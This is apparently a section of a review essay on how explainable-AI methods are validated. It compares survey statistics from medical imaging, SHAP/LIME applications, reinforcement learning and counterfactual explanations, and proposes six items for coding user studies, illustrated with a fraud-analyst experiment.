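The surveys compared so far pool papers written for very different audiences. Someone coding a paper for a survey often can't tell who is supposed to use, for example, a new heatmap for bird photographs, so "tested with users" can only mean that some people took part. Suh and colleagues found that many of the studies they accepted had recruited college students, whose results are weak evidence of how well an explanation works for doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts.

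In a survey of one field, the coder knows the intended user and the task before reading a paper. For example, an explanation of a suspicious spot on a scan is meant for a radiologist, who has to decide what the spot is. The coder can therefore check whether radiologists took part, whether they diagnosed patients or only gave opinions, and whether the cases resembled those in a clinic. The denominator is also easier to defend, because few papers on cancer scans could be excluded on the grounds that they were only meant to study how neural networks work. However, the samples are often small, and a percentage for one field may not hold in another.

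### Experts' opinions in cancer imaging

For *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed and Scopus for papers from 2017 to 2024. They kept 371 studies that applied explainable AI to radiological images, such as CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammograms. They found no validation of the explanations in 178 of these studies (48%). Among the other 193 studies, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 on mixed methods, 10 on quantitative metrics and 8 on clinical knowledge. These add up to 196 because some studies belong to more than one group.

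The category names can mislead. Most of the metrics in the quantitative group measure how well the model predicts, for example by the area under the curve (AUC), a common score for diagnostic models, and not how good the explanations are. Fotopoulos and colleagues point this out, and in their methods section they call this group "performance-based", which is more accurate. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 10 studies as 10 tests of faithfulness.

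Studies in the mixed group usually combined expert feedback with one of the other kinds of validation. If "usually" means more than half of the 74 studies in that group, experts took part in roughly 38% to 48% of the 371 studies, compared with 28% in the expert category alone. The clinical-knowledge group includes studies that compared the results with histopathology (what a pathologist sees in tissue under a microscope).

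The team developed the four categories while reading the papers and published no agreement statistic for them. Another reviewer checked ten random studies from each batch. The team also excluded papers that mention explainability only superficially, so the share of cancer-imaging papers that claim explainability without validating it may be higher than 48%.

Validation was more common for ultrasound (72%) and mammography (77%) than for CT (45%) and MRI (43%). These figures are approximate, because the first two don't match a whole number of studies out of the 63 for ultrasound and 46 for mammography, and seem to come from a subset. The type of explanation may partly explain the difference. About 36% of the CT studies used SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, compared with 7% of the mammography studies, which more often used heatmaps. A radiologist can judge a heatmap drawn over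 a breast scan much more easily than a ranked list of texture measurements. Across the whole review, fewer than a third of the studies that used SHAP asked experts to validate it.

### What a radiologist's approval can show

Cancer researchers often asked experts to evaluate explanations but rarely computed metrics. The reverse was true at the computer science conferences that Nauta and colleagues surveyed, where 58% of papers had a quantitative evaluation and 22% had a user study. Access to experts and test data probably explains much of the difference. A hospital team can ask a radiologist in the same building, while a machine-learning group has benchmark data and code for deletion tests but no clinicians.

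In medicine, the people who judge the explanations are the ones who would use them, but this doesn't put the field clearly ahead, because according to Fotopoulos and colleagues the experts were typically asked only whether an explanation looked reasonable. Like the ratings by the five banking professionals, their approval is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness or better decisions. Comparing an explanation with histopathology has a similar limit, since a tissue sample provides good evidence about the tumour but none about what the model relied on.

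Medical images contain many misleading clues, such as a marker that one clinic's X-ray machine leaves on the image. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, warn that a model relying on such a clue can score well, and that a sensible-looking heatmap can make it seem more trustworthy than it is. Expert opinion is much more useful after a faithfulness test, because once the team knows that the heatmap reflects the model, a dentist's objection to the heatmap suggests a problem with the model.

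Al-Hammad and colleagues gave each of 61 dental studies one main label for its evaluation, including 27 qualitative, 12 expert, 8 quantitative and 6 localization, which compares the highlighted area with one that experts marked. None of the eight quantitative studies ran a formal test of faithfulness. The labels greatly understate how often experts were involved, because 28 studies (46%) had some expert review but only 12 were labelled "expert".

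Some reviews treat a plausible explanation as sufficient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) covers 28 studies and concludes that current methods can give "clinically plausible" explanations and so address whether clinicians can trust and understand the model.

Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, use "application-grounded" for any assessment by experts in the field. A cardiologist who only rates a heatmap would meet this definition but not Doshi-Velez and Kim's stricter one, which requires the expert to do the task. Salih and colleagues also propose literature-grounded evaluation, in which researchers compare the explanation with earlier findings, and guideline-grounded evaluation, in which they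 follow a set of written criteria. Literature-grounded evaluation is another check of plausibility, and it would count against a model that had correctly picked up something new.

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, avoid this problem by coding what the experts did. They collected 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. They count a task as real if the professional uses the explanation to make a decision about a patient's data, and as a proxy if the professional only gives an opinion of the system. They found real tasks in 18 papers and only proxy tasks in the other 24. All 42 papers are application-grounded by the cardiology review's definition, but at most 18 (43%) are by the stricter one, and fewer if the setting must also be realistic.

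Even a study that uses a real task may not show what the explanation contributed. Fourteen of the papers compared professionals working alone with professionals who had an AI's predictions and explanations, so they could not separate the effects of the two. By Babakov and colleagues' count, only two papers compared AI with and without explanations. Sixteen made no comparison at all. Most of the studies had ten or fewer participants, 29 of the 42 reported no statistical test, and none had registered its plan in advance. Half of the papers nevertheless reported a positive effect, and a third reported a mixed one.

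These 42 papers can't show how often medical researchers consult professionals, because the search already required words for evaluation and for experts or users. For the same reason, their 1% share of the 4,044 records screened is even less meaningful than Suh and colleagues' 0.7%.

### Papers that apply a ready-made method

Most people who use explanation methods train a model on their own data, run an existing method (SHAP or LIME) with a few lines of code, and print the resulting chart. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, asked how many papers that do this call a model explainable without evaluating the explanations.

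They searched Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2022 that apply AI to a problem and refer to SHAP or LIME. Of the 487 results, 286 were open access, and the first author read the 281 that could be downloaded. The final set has 187 papers, all of which describe their model as explainable or interpretable. A paper counted as evaluated if it contained any scientific experiment on the quality of the explanations. Even case studies counted, but 152 papers (81%) had no such experiment.

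Their breakdown by method makes it possible to separate inventors from adopters:

| What the paper used | Papers | Evaluated | Share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method of explanation | 49 | 16 | 33% |
| SHAP | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| LIME | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Several existing methods | 19 | 6 | 32% |

Of the 138 papers that only used existing methods, 19 (14%) evaluated them. This share is 19 percentage points lower than for papers with a new method, plus or minus about 14 points. Including papers that only use existing methods in the denominator therefore lowers the percentage, at least in this sample. The share was higher among papers that used several methods, which is unsurprising because they often compared the methods in order to evaluate the explanations.

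One person made all these decisions, and the restriction to open-access papers removed about 40% of the search results. The 81% covers only papers that refer to SHAP or LIME, not explainable AI as a whole. But it would still be a majority unless the coding error were very large.

A bank that installs SHAP can rely partly on its inventors' tests. The inventors are responsible for showing that the software calculates Shapley values correctly and for comparing it with rival methods, and they can do both with public data and models. The bank needn't repeat that work. But the inventors could not test SHAP on the bank's own case, because they didn't know its fraud model, which features tend to occur together, what a typical transfer looks like, or what its analysts have to decide. Mainali and Weber argue that the quality of explanations varies so much between applications that each new use needs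 its own evaluation. They cite work on breast-tumour images in which experts found the output of SHAP, LIME and a third well-known method unhelpful.

The bank therefore needs at least a deletion test on its own model, repeated with different choices of "typical" transfer. If it also claims that the lists help its analysts, it should test that claim in a trial with them. This would be a lot to ask of a paper that uses one SHAP chart to illustrate a point about fraud. Such a paper could instead include the chart without calling the model explainable.

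### Reinforcement learning and counterfactual explanations

Other surveys cover one type of model or explanation across many applications. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, such as points in a game. Explaining these actions is harder than explaining a single fraud score, because an action may only make sense as part of a long plan. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reviews 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 and reports that 17 did no user testing.

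That leaves eight papers, or 32%, although Wells and Bednarz name nine with participants. The difference hardly matters in a sample of 25, since the 95% confidence interval for 8 of 25 runs from about 17% to 52%. Three of the nine papers used workers recruited online and two used students. Wells and Bednarz complain that another three give too little detail about their participants. The last one consulted three experts in deep learning about a tool that helps developers inspect an agent during training. The experts were the tool's intended users, but they had also helped to build it.

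The subject matter here limits what a coder can judge. Sixteen of the 25 papers used video games, and it is hard to say who needs an explanation of a program that plays a game such as Pac-Man. A test can still show whether people learn from an explanation. In one of the better studies, 120 participants watched a program play the strategy game StarCraft II and then predicted its next action. Explanations improved their understanding and satisfaction but made no significant difference to their trust. The study doesn't show whether the same explanations would help someone supervise a robot or a self-driving car, and only a handful of the 25 papers dealt with either.

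For the bank's suspicious transfer, a correct counterfactual explanation would be "the model would not have flagged this transfer if both the amount and the number of transfers had been normal". *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveys 117 papers, nearly all from 2016 to early 2021, which propose 100 distinct methods for generating such explanations.

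They give several percentages for user testing, and it is easy to quote the wrong one:

- 36 of the 117 papers (31%) contain a user study.
- 25 of the 100 papers that propose a method test that method on people (25%).
- 7 of the 100 compare it with another method in a user study (7%).

According to the abstract, 21% of the methods had user tests. That figure seems to be 25 divided by 117, which mixes the two denominators, so 25% is the figure to cite. It is well within the margin of error of the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found among papers with new methods of all kinds. The 31% is higher because it includes studies of counterfactuals in general, which often compare counterfactuals with no explanation.

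The seven comparisons are the most telling result. A developer at the bank has 100 methods to choose from, and a study showing that counterfactuals are better than nothing doesn't help with that choice. In practice the developer has to rely on computed metrics. A common one, sparsity, rewards explanations that change few features. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by a group in Ulm in which people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with only one. A method that does best on sparsity could therefore produce explanations that people like less. Ratings aren't the same as understanding, but the only justification for the metric was a guess about what people find easy to take in.

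A general survey would struggle to find this. Because the papers all produce the same kind of explanation, Keane and colleagues could ask whether researchers had ever checked the field's most popular metrics against people's judgments. Another standard measure is closeness to the original input, and they knew of no user study showing which way of calculating distance matches human judgment.

### Comparing the fields

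An empty cell in the table below means the review didn't code the category or didn't code it clearly enough to give a share. The last row repeats the results from the twelve computer science conferences for comparison.

| Field or method | Survey | Years | Denominator | No evaluation | Evaluated with people | Evaluated with intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer imaging | Fotopoulos and colleagues | 2017–2024 | 371 studies | 48% | about 38–48% | |
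| Dental imaging | Al-Hammad and colleagues | 2022–2026 | 61 studies | | at least 46% | |
| Applications that refer to SHAP or LIME | Mainali and Weber | 2016–2022 | 187 papers | 81% | | |
| Reinforcement learning | Wells and Bednarz | 2017–2019 | 25 papers | | 32% | |
| Counterfactual explanations | Keane and colleagues | 2016–2021 | 100 papers with a method | | 25% | |
| New methods at twelve conferences | Nauta and colleagues | 2014–2020 | 312 papers | 33% (examples only) | 22% | 5% (domain experts) |

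The medical reviews have the highest shares of evaluation with people, but they count both controlled experiments and a clinician's opinion of a few heatmaps. The reviews of reinforcement learning and counterfactuals define a user test more strictly, or at least differently, so the ranking is weak evidence of which field is more careful.

The 48% and the 81% with no evaluation are also hard to compare. The cancer review counted an expert's opinion as validation, and many cancer studies used heatmaps, which lend themselves to such opinions. The papers in the other review mostly used SHAP on its own. Both reviews found low rates for SHAP. Experts validated it in fewer than a third of the cancer studies that used it, and only a tenth of the papers in the other review that used it alone evaluated it by any means.

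The last column is nearly empty, which is disappointing because knowing the intended user is the main advantage of a narrow survey. The cancer review comes closest to filling it. Its experts were doctors, radiologists and other clinicians, but the published categories combine "expert" with "user" and don't record what either did. Only 45 of the 371 studies (12%) reported even partial integration into a decision-support system, the software through which clinicians would receive the model's advice, so tests in a clinic's normal workflow are probably even rarer.

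Fotopoulos and colleagues have already identified papers that could supply much of the missing information. Someone would need to reread the studies in the expert and mixed groups, of which there are at most 178, and record whether the clinicians in each study made a diagnosis and whether they also made one with the model's prediction but no explanation.

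## Checking who the users were and what they did

A survey that records only whether a paper has a user study would give the same code to two very different papers about the bank's feature lists. In one, 40 fraud analysts could decide what to do with real transfers, sometimes with the lists and sometimes without. In the other, the inventors could ask a few colleagues whether the lists make sense. To tell these papers apart, coders need a second level of codes that describe what happened in each study. Several reviews have collected only papers with user studies and coded some of these details.

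### Six items for each study

The following items would separate the two papers:

| Item | What the coder writes down |
|---|---|
| Participants | who they were, whether they would use the system in real life, and any tie to the authors |
| Task | whether they rated the explanation, predicted the model's output, or made the decision the system is for |
| Outcome | whether the researchers measured opinions, understanding or the quality of decisions |
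| Comparison | what people saw in the condition without this explanation |
| Sample size | how many people took part, how many cases each saw, and why the researchers chose those numbers |
| Setting | real or invented cases, a working model or a mock-up, the workplace or a web page |

Recording plain facts is safer than judging whether a study was "realistic", because reviewers disagree about what is realistic enough. In a Wizard of Oz study, for example, participants see a mock-up instead of a working AI system. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, accept such studies because they can still show what users prefer. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers 82 user studies, requires a real model and explanations generated by a program, because a mock-up can hide the limits of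 real methods.

People can apply codes like these fairly consistently. Peters and Carman each coded all 220 of their papers separately, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The hardest code was whether a paper's conclusions went beyond the people it tested. Two outsiders applied that code to a quarter of the papers, and their kappas with the original coding were 0.66 and 0.74. In Kim and colleagues' review, only one person extracted the details from each paper, so the shares below have no such check.

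### Intended users and stand-ins

Kim and colleagues searched five databases in November 2023 and selected 73 papers, which contain 77 user studies. All the papers concern decision-support systems that work with tables or text. They count a participant as an end-user only if that person would use the system's output to make a decision. A doctor testing a diagnosis tool qualifies, as does a social media user testing a fake-news detector, but a member of the public testing the diagnosis tool does not.

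| Participants | Studies | Share | Average number of people | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users who are experts | 26 | 34% | 24 | 2 to 124 |
| Intended users who are lay people | 18 | 23% | 141 | 11 to 500 |
| People who would not use the system | 33 | 43% | 165 | 5 to 1,343 |

So 57% of the studies had intended users as participants. This seems to conflict with the view of Pičulin and colleagues, who analysed 607 papers with user studies and write in their lay summary that these "rarely reflect real-world users or applications". The two teams may have different standards. Almost anyone is an intended user of a fake-news detector, so a study of one can meet Kim and colleagues' definition with participants from the internet, even if the application is artificial. The two sets of papers also differ. Kim and colleagues left out studies of image data, robots and chatbots, as well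 as every study with only one condition, and the last rule probably removed many quick opinion surveys.

The share of studies with experts also varies a lot between reviews. It is 34% in Kim and colleagues' set (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), but Peters and Carman found domain experts such as clinicians and lawyers in only 23 of their 220 papers, or 10% (7% to 15%). Chance cannot explain that gap, and the two sets of papers differ. A third of Kim and colleagues' papers came from healthcare and education, where researchers often work near the doctors or teachers they need. Kim and colleagues' papers are also more recent, with 93% from 2021 or later compared with 65% of Peters and Carman's. Neither figure is a safe estimate for user studies in general.

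Peters and Carman coded 152 papers (69%) as testing only lay users. This category includes both potential users of the system and crowdworkers standing in for them, so we can't tell from it how many studies had the right participants. In 107 of the 152 papers, they found no sign that the researchers had asked about or classified participants' technical background. Someone who programs for a living may already know how to read a chart of Shapley values, so a lay sample that happens to include many programmers could make the chart seem clearer than most people would find it.

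*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies from different fields, gives separate design goals for AI novices and for data experts, who use machine learning in their work but do not develop it. A fraud analyst might belong to either group, so anyone classifying user studies should record what participants knew as well as their occupation.

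### Real tasks, but often only opinions

Studies that recruit the right participants may still give them the wrong task. Kim and colleagues classify 36 of their 73 papers (49%) as application-grounded. The share was 12 of 16 (75%) in healthcare and 8 of 9 (89%) in education, but only 16 of 48 (33%) in all other fields. Babakov and colleagues found real tasks in a smaller share of their medical papers, 43%, but they also included papers that made no comparison. The healthcare share in Kim and colleagues is also imprecise because it is based on 16 papers, with a confidence interval from about 51% to 90%.

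The 44 studies with intended users must come from at least 40 different papers. Only 36 papers are application-grounded, so in at least four papers the intended users did a simplified task or used what Kim and colleagues call a playground application. Such an application does a task that hardly matters in itself, such as predicting house prices from a well-known practice dataset.

Even the 49% overstates how often researchers checked whether an explanation helped people do their jobs. Only 19 of the 73 papers measured performance, which includes doing the task better and discovering something new. So at least 17 of the 36 application-grounded papers had intended users and a real task but did not measure how well the users performed. At most 26% of all the papers combined intended users, a real task and a measure of performance, and the share is lower if some of the 19 tested stand-ins for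 the intended users.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, by Rong and colleagues, points the same way. They looked for papers containing a term for explanations and a term for user studies in five recent years of nine conferences. Five of these concern how people interact with computers or the social effects of algorithms (CHI, IUI, UIST, CSCW and FAccT), and four concern machine learning or AI (ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI). They kept 97 papers that used an explainable model or technique and assessed it with people. Counting the papers they list under each outcome gives these totals:

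| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, including satisfaction, mental workload and finding faults in the model | 48 | 49% |
| Understanding of the model or the explanation | 44 | 45% |
| Trust | 31 | 32% |
| Performance of people working with the AI | 20 | 21% |

Many papers appear in more than one row. The 21% leaves out some useful tests. Fifteen of the usability papers asked people to detect undesired behaviour in a model, and some of these papers counted the bugs people found. Detecting such behaviour may well be a developer's real task, but many of the 15 asked people only whether the model seemed fair.

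Trust is hard to interpret as an outcome. Some researchers ask participants whether they trust the system, while others count how often participants follow its advice. These measures can disagree: Rong and colleagues cite a study in which people said they trusted a model but did not follow it. More agreement with the model can also be harmful, as when an analyst accepts a wrong score. Increased trust therefore counts as a benefit only if the researchers also recorded when the model was right. In Kim and colleagues' set of 77 studies, 46 measured trust in the system and 20 measured performance on the task. They note that "trust" was one of their search words, so the gap may be smaller in the literature as a whole.

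People's reports of whether they understand a model often disagree with tests of their understanding, such as having them predict the model's output. In one experiment, people rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it. Rong and colleagues list 22 papers that asked people whether they understood and 25 that tested them, but only nine papers did both. A coder should record separately whether people said they understood and whether they passed a test.

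Kim and colleagues found that only 19 of the 73 papers (26%) used a questionnaire or other evaluation framework that at least one other paper in the set also used. Four studies used the same scale for satisfaction with explanations, but none kept its original form, which has nine statements with three possible answers each. Two dropped one statement and offered five answers, another kept five statements and offered seven answers, and the fourth did not describe its version. The same average score may therefore mean different things in different studies.

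The setting can change the result even when the participants and the questions stay the same. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which explanations in self-driving cars increased trust when the driving was simulated, but not when participants saw footage from real roads. They also cite evidence that people may prefer one explanation in a simplified task and a different one in the real application. A review that codes only participants and outcomes would miss the effect of the setting.

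### Comparing an explanation with nothing or with a placebo

The bank could show some analysts only the fraud score, to test whether adding a list helps, or show some a rival method's list, to test which list is better. But as Rong and colleagues point out, a comparison between explanation methods always has a winner, even if none of them helps. They therefore recommend including a group with no explanation. Among the papers that compared trust with and without explanations, only about half found that explanations increased it.

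Even when a study includes a group that gets no explanation, people in the other group may like an explanation just because the system gave them one. Researchers can test for this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no real information, for example "The model flagged this transfer because it rated the risk as high." Some early research suggests that placebos can satisfy users about as much as informative explanations do.

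Here is an invented example. Three groups of analysts rate their satisfaction with the system from 1 to 5:

| What the analysts see | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The score alone | 3.1 |
| The score and a placebo | 3.9 |
| The score and the feature list | 4.0 |

Without the placebo group, the bank would report that its lists raised satisfaction by 0.9 points, not knowing that any explanation-like text would have raised it by 0.8. A placebo can also be useful when the outcome is correct decisions, because extra text of any kind may make analysts slow down and look again.

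Rong and colleagues also use "placebo" for randomly generated explanations, but these can mislead people. A random list might put the hour first for a transfer whose score didn't depend on the hour. People shown the real list could then do better only because the random one confused the comparison group, so the coder should record what that group saw.

Pičulin and colleagues made the largest check of such comparisons. They report that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. This statement comes from their abstract, which gives no percentages. It could mean that each of the four features is missing from most studies, or only that most studies lack at least one of them. The second reading would be true even if nearly every study had a baseline, as long as few used placebos. The abstract is therefore good evidence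 that most user studies lack at least one of the four features, but not that most lack any particular one.

The other reviews provide little evidence of how often papers compare AI with and without explanations. Kim and colleagues included only papers that compared at least two conditions, and some of their 73 papers compare only different explanations. Babakov and colleagues found that only two of 42 medical papers compared AI with and without explanations, but this finding covers only medicine.

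To reproduce a user study, another team needs the questions, cases and explanations exactly as participants saw them. Collins shows in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that major conferences do not require these. CHI strongly encourages supplementary material but labels that submission step optional. IUI also makes it optional, while NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and new datasets. A coder can check for questions, cases and explanations separately, which is more useful than a single yes or no for "reproducible".

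### Small samples and broad conclusions

Peters and Carman checked whether researchers gave any reason for the number of people they tested, and found none in 194 of the 220 papers (88%). They would have accepted even a limited budget, a rule of thumb or consistency with earlier studies. They found no reason in any of the 27 papers with purely qualitative studies either, although interviewers can say that they stopped when new interviews brought up nothing new. Researchers described their work as preliminary, a pilot or exploratory in only 11 of the 220 papers, which might have excused the lack of a reason.

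For a study that compares groups, the best justification is usually a power analysis. This is a calculation, made before the study, of how many participants it takes to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is

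participants per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the group averages, divided by how much individuals typically vary (the standard deviation). A medium-sized effect of *d* = 0.5 requires about 64 people per group. The average expert study in Kim and colleagues' set had 24 participants in total. Split into two groups of 12, they could reliably detect only an effect of about *d* = 1.15. Suppose fraud analysts' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The bank's list would then have to raise accuracy by more than 11 points, and the study could easily miss an improvement of 5 points that would save a lot of money.

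Researchers need fewer experts if each one works both with and without the explanation, on different cases. They then need about 8 / *d*² people, where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, 24 analysts are enough to detect an average improvement of about 5 points. Around 30% of the papers in Rong and colleagues' review used this kind of design, which is especially common when participants need rare expertise. One of their examples had 14 medical professionals, and another had five radiologists.

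A sample may be large enough even if the paper doesn't justify its size, but the 26 papers in Peters and Carman's set that gave a justification did tend to have larger samples. Their main result also holds without the 14 papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, as 88% of the remaining 206 still gave no justification. That share is based on the appendix's count of 25 papers with a justification. An earlier line in the appendix gives 36, which is impossible because only 26 of all 220 papers had one.

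They also examined how broadly the papers stated their conclusions, and classified 150 (68%) as generalising beyond the people studied. A paper was classified this way if it had one broad sentence in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion. For example, they object to "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'" and suggest writing that explanations led participants to view errors that way. This rule is strict, because many scientists write their main result in the present tense and list its limits elsewhere. The 68% therefore measures wording more than what the researchers believed.

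It is more worrying that 127 of the 150 papers that generalised gave no reason for their sample size. If authors matched their claims to their evidence, quantitative papers with broader conclusions should have larger samples. Peters and Carman found no clear sign of this, though the result was borderline (p = 0.061). Among peer-reviewed papers alone, those with broader conclusions did have significantly larger samples (p = 0.027), so the results don't show that authors ignore sample size when they generalise.

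A large sample can also be too uniform. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), the same two researchers found that most of the user studies they reviewed had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. One claim they reworded was that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". A thousand participants from one country cannot show whether this is true elsewhere, so the coder should record the country next to the sample size.

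### One study coded on all six items

Suppose the bank's data scientists invite 12 of its software engineers to a video call. Two of the engineers helped build the fraud model. The data scientists show them ten flagged transfers, each with its feature list, and ask how far they agree that "this explanation helps me understand why the transfer was flagged". The average answer is 4.2 out of 5. In their paper, the data scientists conclude that feature lists help users detect fraud.

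| Item | What happened | What a test on the real task would need |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 software engineers, two of whom helped to build the model | fraud analysts with no part in the project |
| Task | rating the lists | approving, blocking or escalating transfers |
| Outcome | agreement with one statement | correct decisions, time taken and money lost |
| Comparison | none | the score alone, and ideally a placebo as well |
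| Sample size | 12 people and ten transfers, with no reason given | enough analysts and transfers to detect the smallest improvement worth having |
| Setting | a video call about transfers that the authors picked | a normal mix of transfers in the analysts' own software, with the usual time pressure |

The study falls short on every item, but most surveys would still count it as a user study. Suh and colleagues would score the paper 1. Nauta and colleagues would record both a user study and a quantitative evaluation, so the paper would no longer belong to the group with only anecdotal evidence. Peters and Carman would include the study because it has more than five participants, and would code it as a study of technical experts with a broad conclusion and no stated reason for its sample size. Kim and colleagues would leave it out because it has only one condition.

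Fixing a single item would not be enough. If 12 fraud analysts replaced the engineers, the paper would count as a study with domain experts, but its only evidence would still be their opinion of the lists. If instead the engineers had to approve or block transfers with and without the lists, the study would measure performance, but only that of people who don't do this work. The table also shows improvements the data scientists could make without recruiting analysts, such as adding a group that sees only the score or choosing the transfers at random.

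Some published studies don't report enough to fill in the whole table. For example, Suh and colleagues accepted 13 studies that didn't give the number of participants. In such cases a coder should write "not reported" rather than guess, because a study with missing details may be either good or very weak.

### Why these reviews cannot show how common user studies are

Like Peters and Carman, the other teams accepted only papers with a user study, so none of these reviews can show what share of XAI papers has one. To show how rare user studies are, Rong and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% from Nauta and colleagues.

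The other conditions of entry shape the results too:

| Review | Size | Some of the conditions for including a study |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Carman | 220 papers | a word such as "user", "consumer" or "developer" in the searched record; more than five participants |
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers | published at one of nine conferences; a search term for user studies |
| *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* | 82 studies | a healthcare topic; a real model; computed explanations |
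| Kim and colleagues | 73 papers | "trust", "understandable", "meaningful" or "interpretable" in the abstract; at least two conditions; no image data |

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers both AI and older technology, such as phishing warnings and search engines that explain their results. A percentage from any of these reviews applies only to the studies that met that review's inclusion criteria.

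Dividing the number of included papers by the number of search results does not show how often papers test explanations with users. The healthcare review's team screened 8,226 titles and abstracts and kept 82 studies (1%), but they discarded papers for many reasons besides the lack of a user study, for example because people had written the explanations. Kim and colleagues left terms for human testing out of their search because "users" was too restrictive and "evaluation" too broad, but the 73 papers they kept out of 1,655 (4%) exclude every user study of heatmaps on images.

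The number of user studies that met Kim and colleagues' conditions rose mainly because the field grew. They conclude that evaluating explanations with users is relatively recent, because 93% of the papers they included appeared in 2021 or later. But 86% of all the papers their search found also date from those years, and the share they included fell from 7% of the results for 2021 to 4% for both 2022 and 2023.

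Multiplying the share of papers with a user study by the share of user studies that had experts gives the share of papers that tested explanations with experts, provided both percentages describe the same papers, as they do for Nauta and colleagues' 5%. When the percentages come from different reviews, the result depends heavily on which reviews are combined. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% gives about 4% with Kim and colleagues' share of experts, but about 1% with Peters and Carman's. To get a reliable answer, a team would have to collect papers without using words for human testing as search terms, find the user studies among them, and code the six items for each study.

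## Explaining why tests on real tasks stay rare

At the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues surveyed, about 5% of the papers that introduced a new method included a study with domain experts, and probably fewer tested whether the experts did their real work better. People who write about this shortage blame the cost of such studies, the rewards for publishing new methods, the distance between research communities, and confusion about what an explanation should achieve. Most of them argue from experience, but each proposed cause implies that user studies should be more common where that cause is weaker, so the survey counts can partly test these claims.

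### Cost and access to experts

The most familiar explanation is cost. Baer and colleagues write that user studies are rare partly because they are expensive and slow, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give the same reason as an anecdotal impression. Neither team provides figures. The fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues gives a better idea of what a test on a real task requires.

The study took place at a large online merchant whose fraud model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts decide on the ones in between. The team needed the merchant's cooperation, its working model, and records from a set of 231,362 orders from autumn 2019. The team also needed these analysts, and there were only three. They reviewed 500 orders under each of seven conditions, or 3,500 in all, and could approve an order,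 decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst.

The main outcome was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent order counted as a loss of three times its value. Blocking a legitimate one counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, since the customer might pay another way or never return. The team chose these weights after analysing the data and consulting the analysts. It also added ten minutes to the decision time of every escalated order for the senior analyst's work. The last column below removes those ten minutes, using the published escalation rates.

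| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Average time | Time without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s | 44 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| The same, with a TreeSHAP list | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s | 48 s |
| The same, with a TreeInterpreter list | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s | 49 s |
| The same, with a LIME list | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s | 42 s |
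| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s | 49 s |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s | 53 s |

TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter both explain models built from decision trees, and TreeSHAP does so by calculating Shapley values. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost or the share of correct decisions, compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, both significant differences, although 4 to 6 of those seconds come from the assumed penalty. The analysts still felt better informed with explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the analysts were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone.

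The study has limits that a larger budget might not have removed. The analysts completed the stages in a fixed order, so experience could have affected the comparison, though practice would normally make people faster, not slower. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, so each condition had only about 75 frauds. The study found no sign of a moderate benefit but could have missed one.

Excluding the penalty, the reviews took about 45 hours of the analysts' time, or 15 hours each. The paper doesn't report how many weeks this was spread over. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), two members of the team, recall in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that the analysts periodically took time from their daily work to participate, which posed "many logistical challenges". Fifteen hours per person isn't much, so the hard part was probably getting access to a company's model, records and staff. A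 deletion test on the same 3,500 orders would need the model and records but no staff, and a program could repeat it the same afternoon if someone found a bug.

The experience led members of the team to start a later project, on matching submitted papers to reviewers, with a simplified task and stand-in participants. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's prediction. The team's choice of a simplified task is direct evidence that cost can push researchers away from real tasks, though it comes from a single team.

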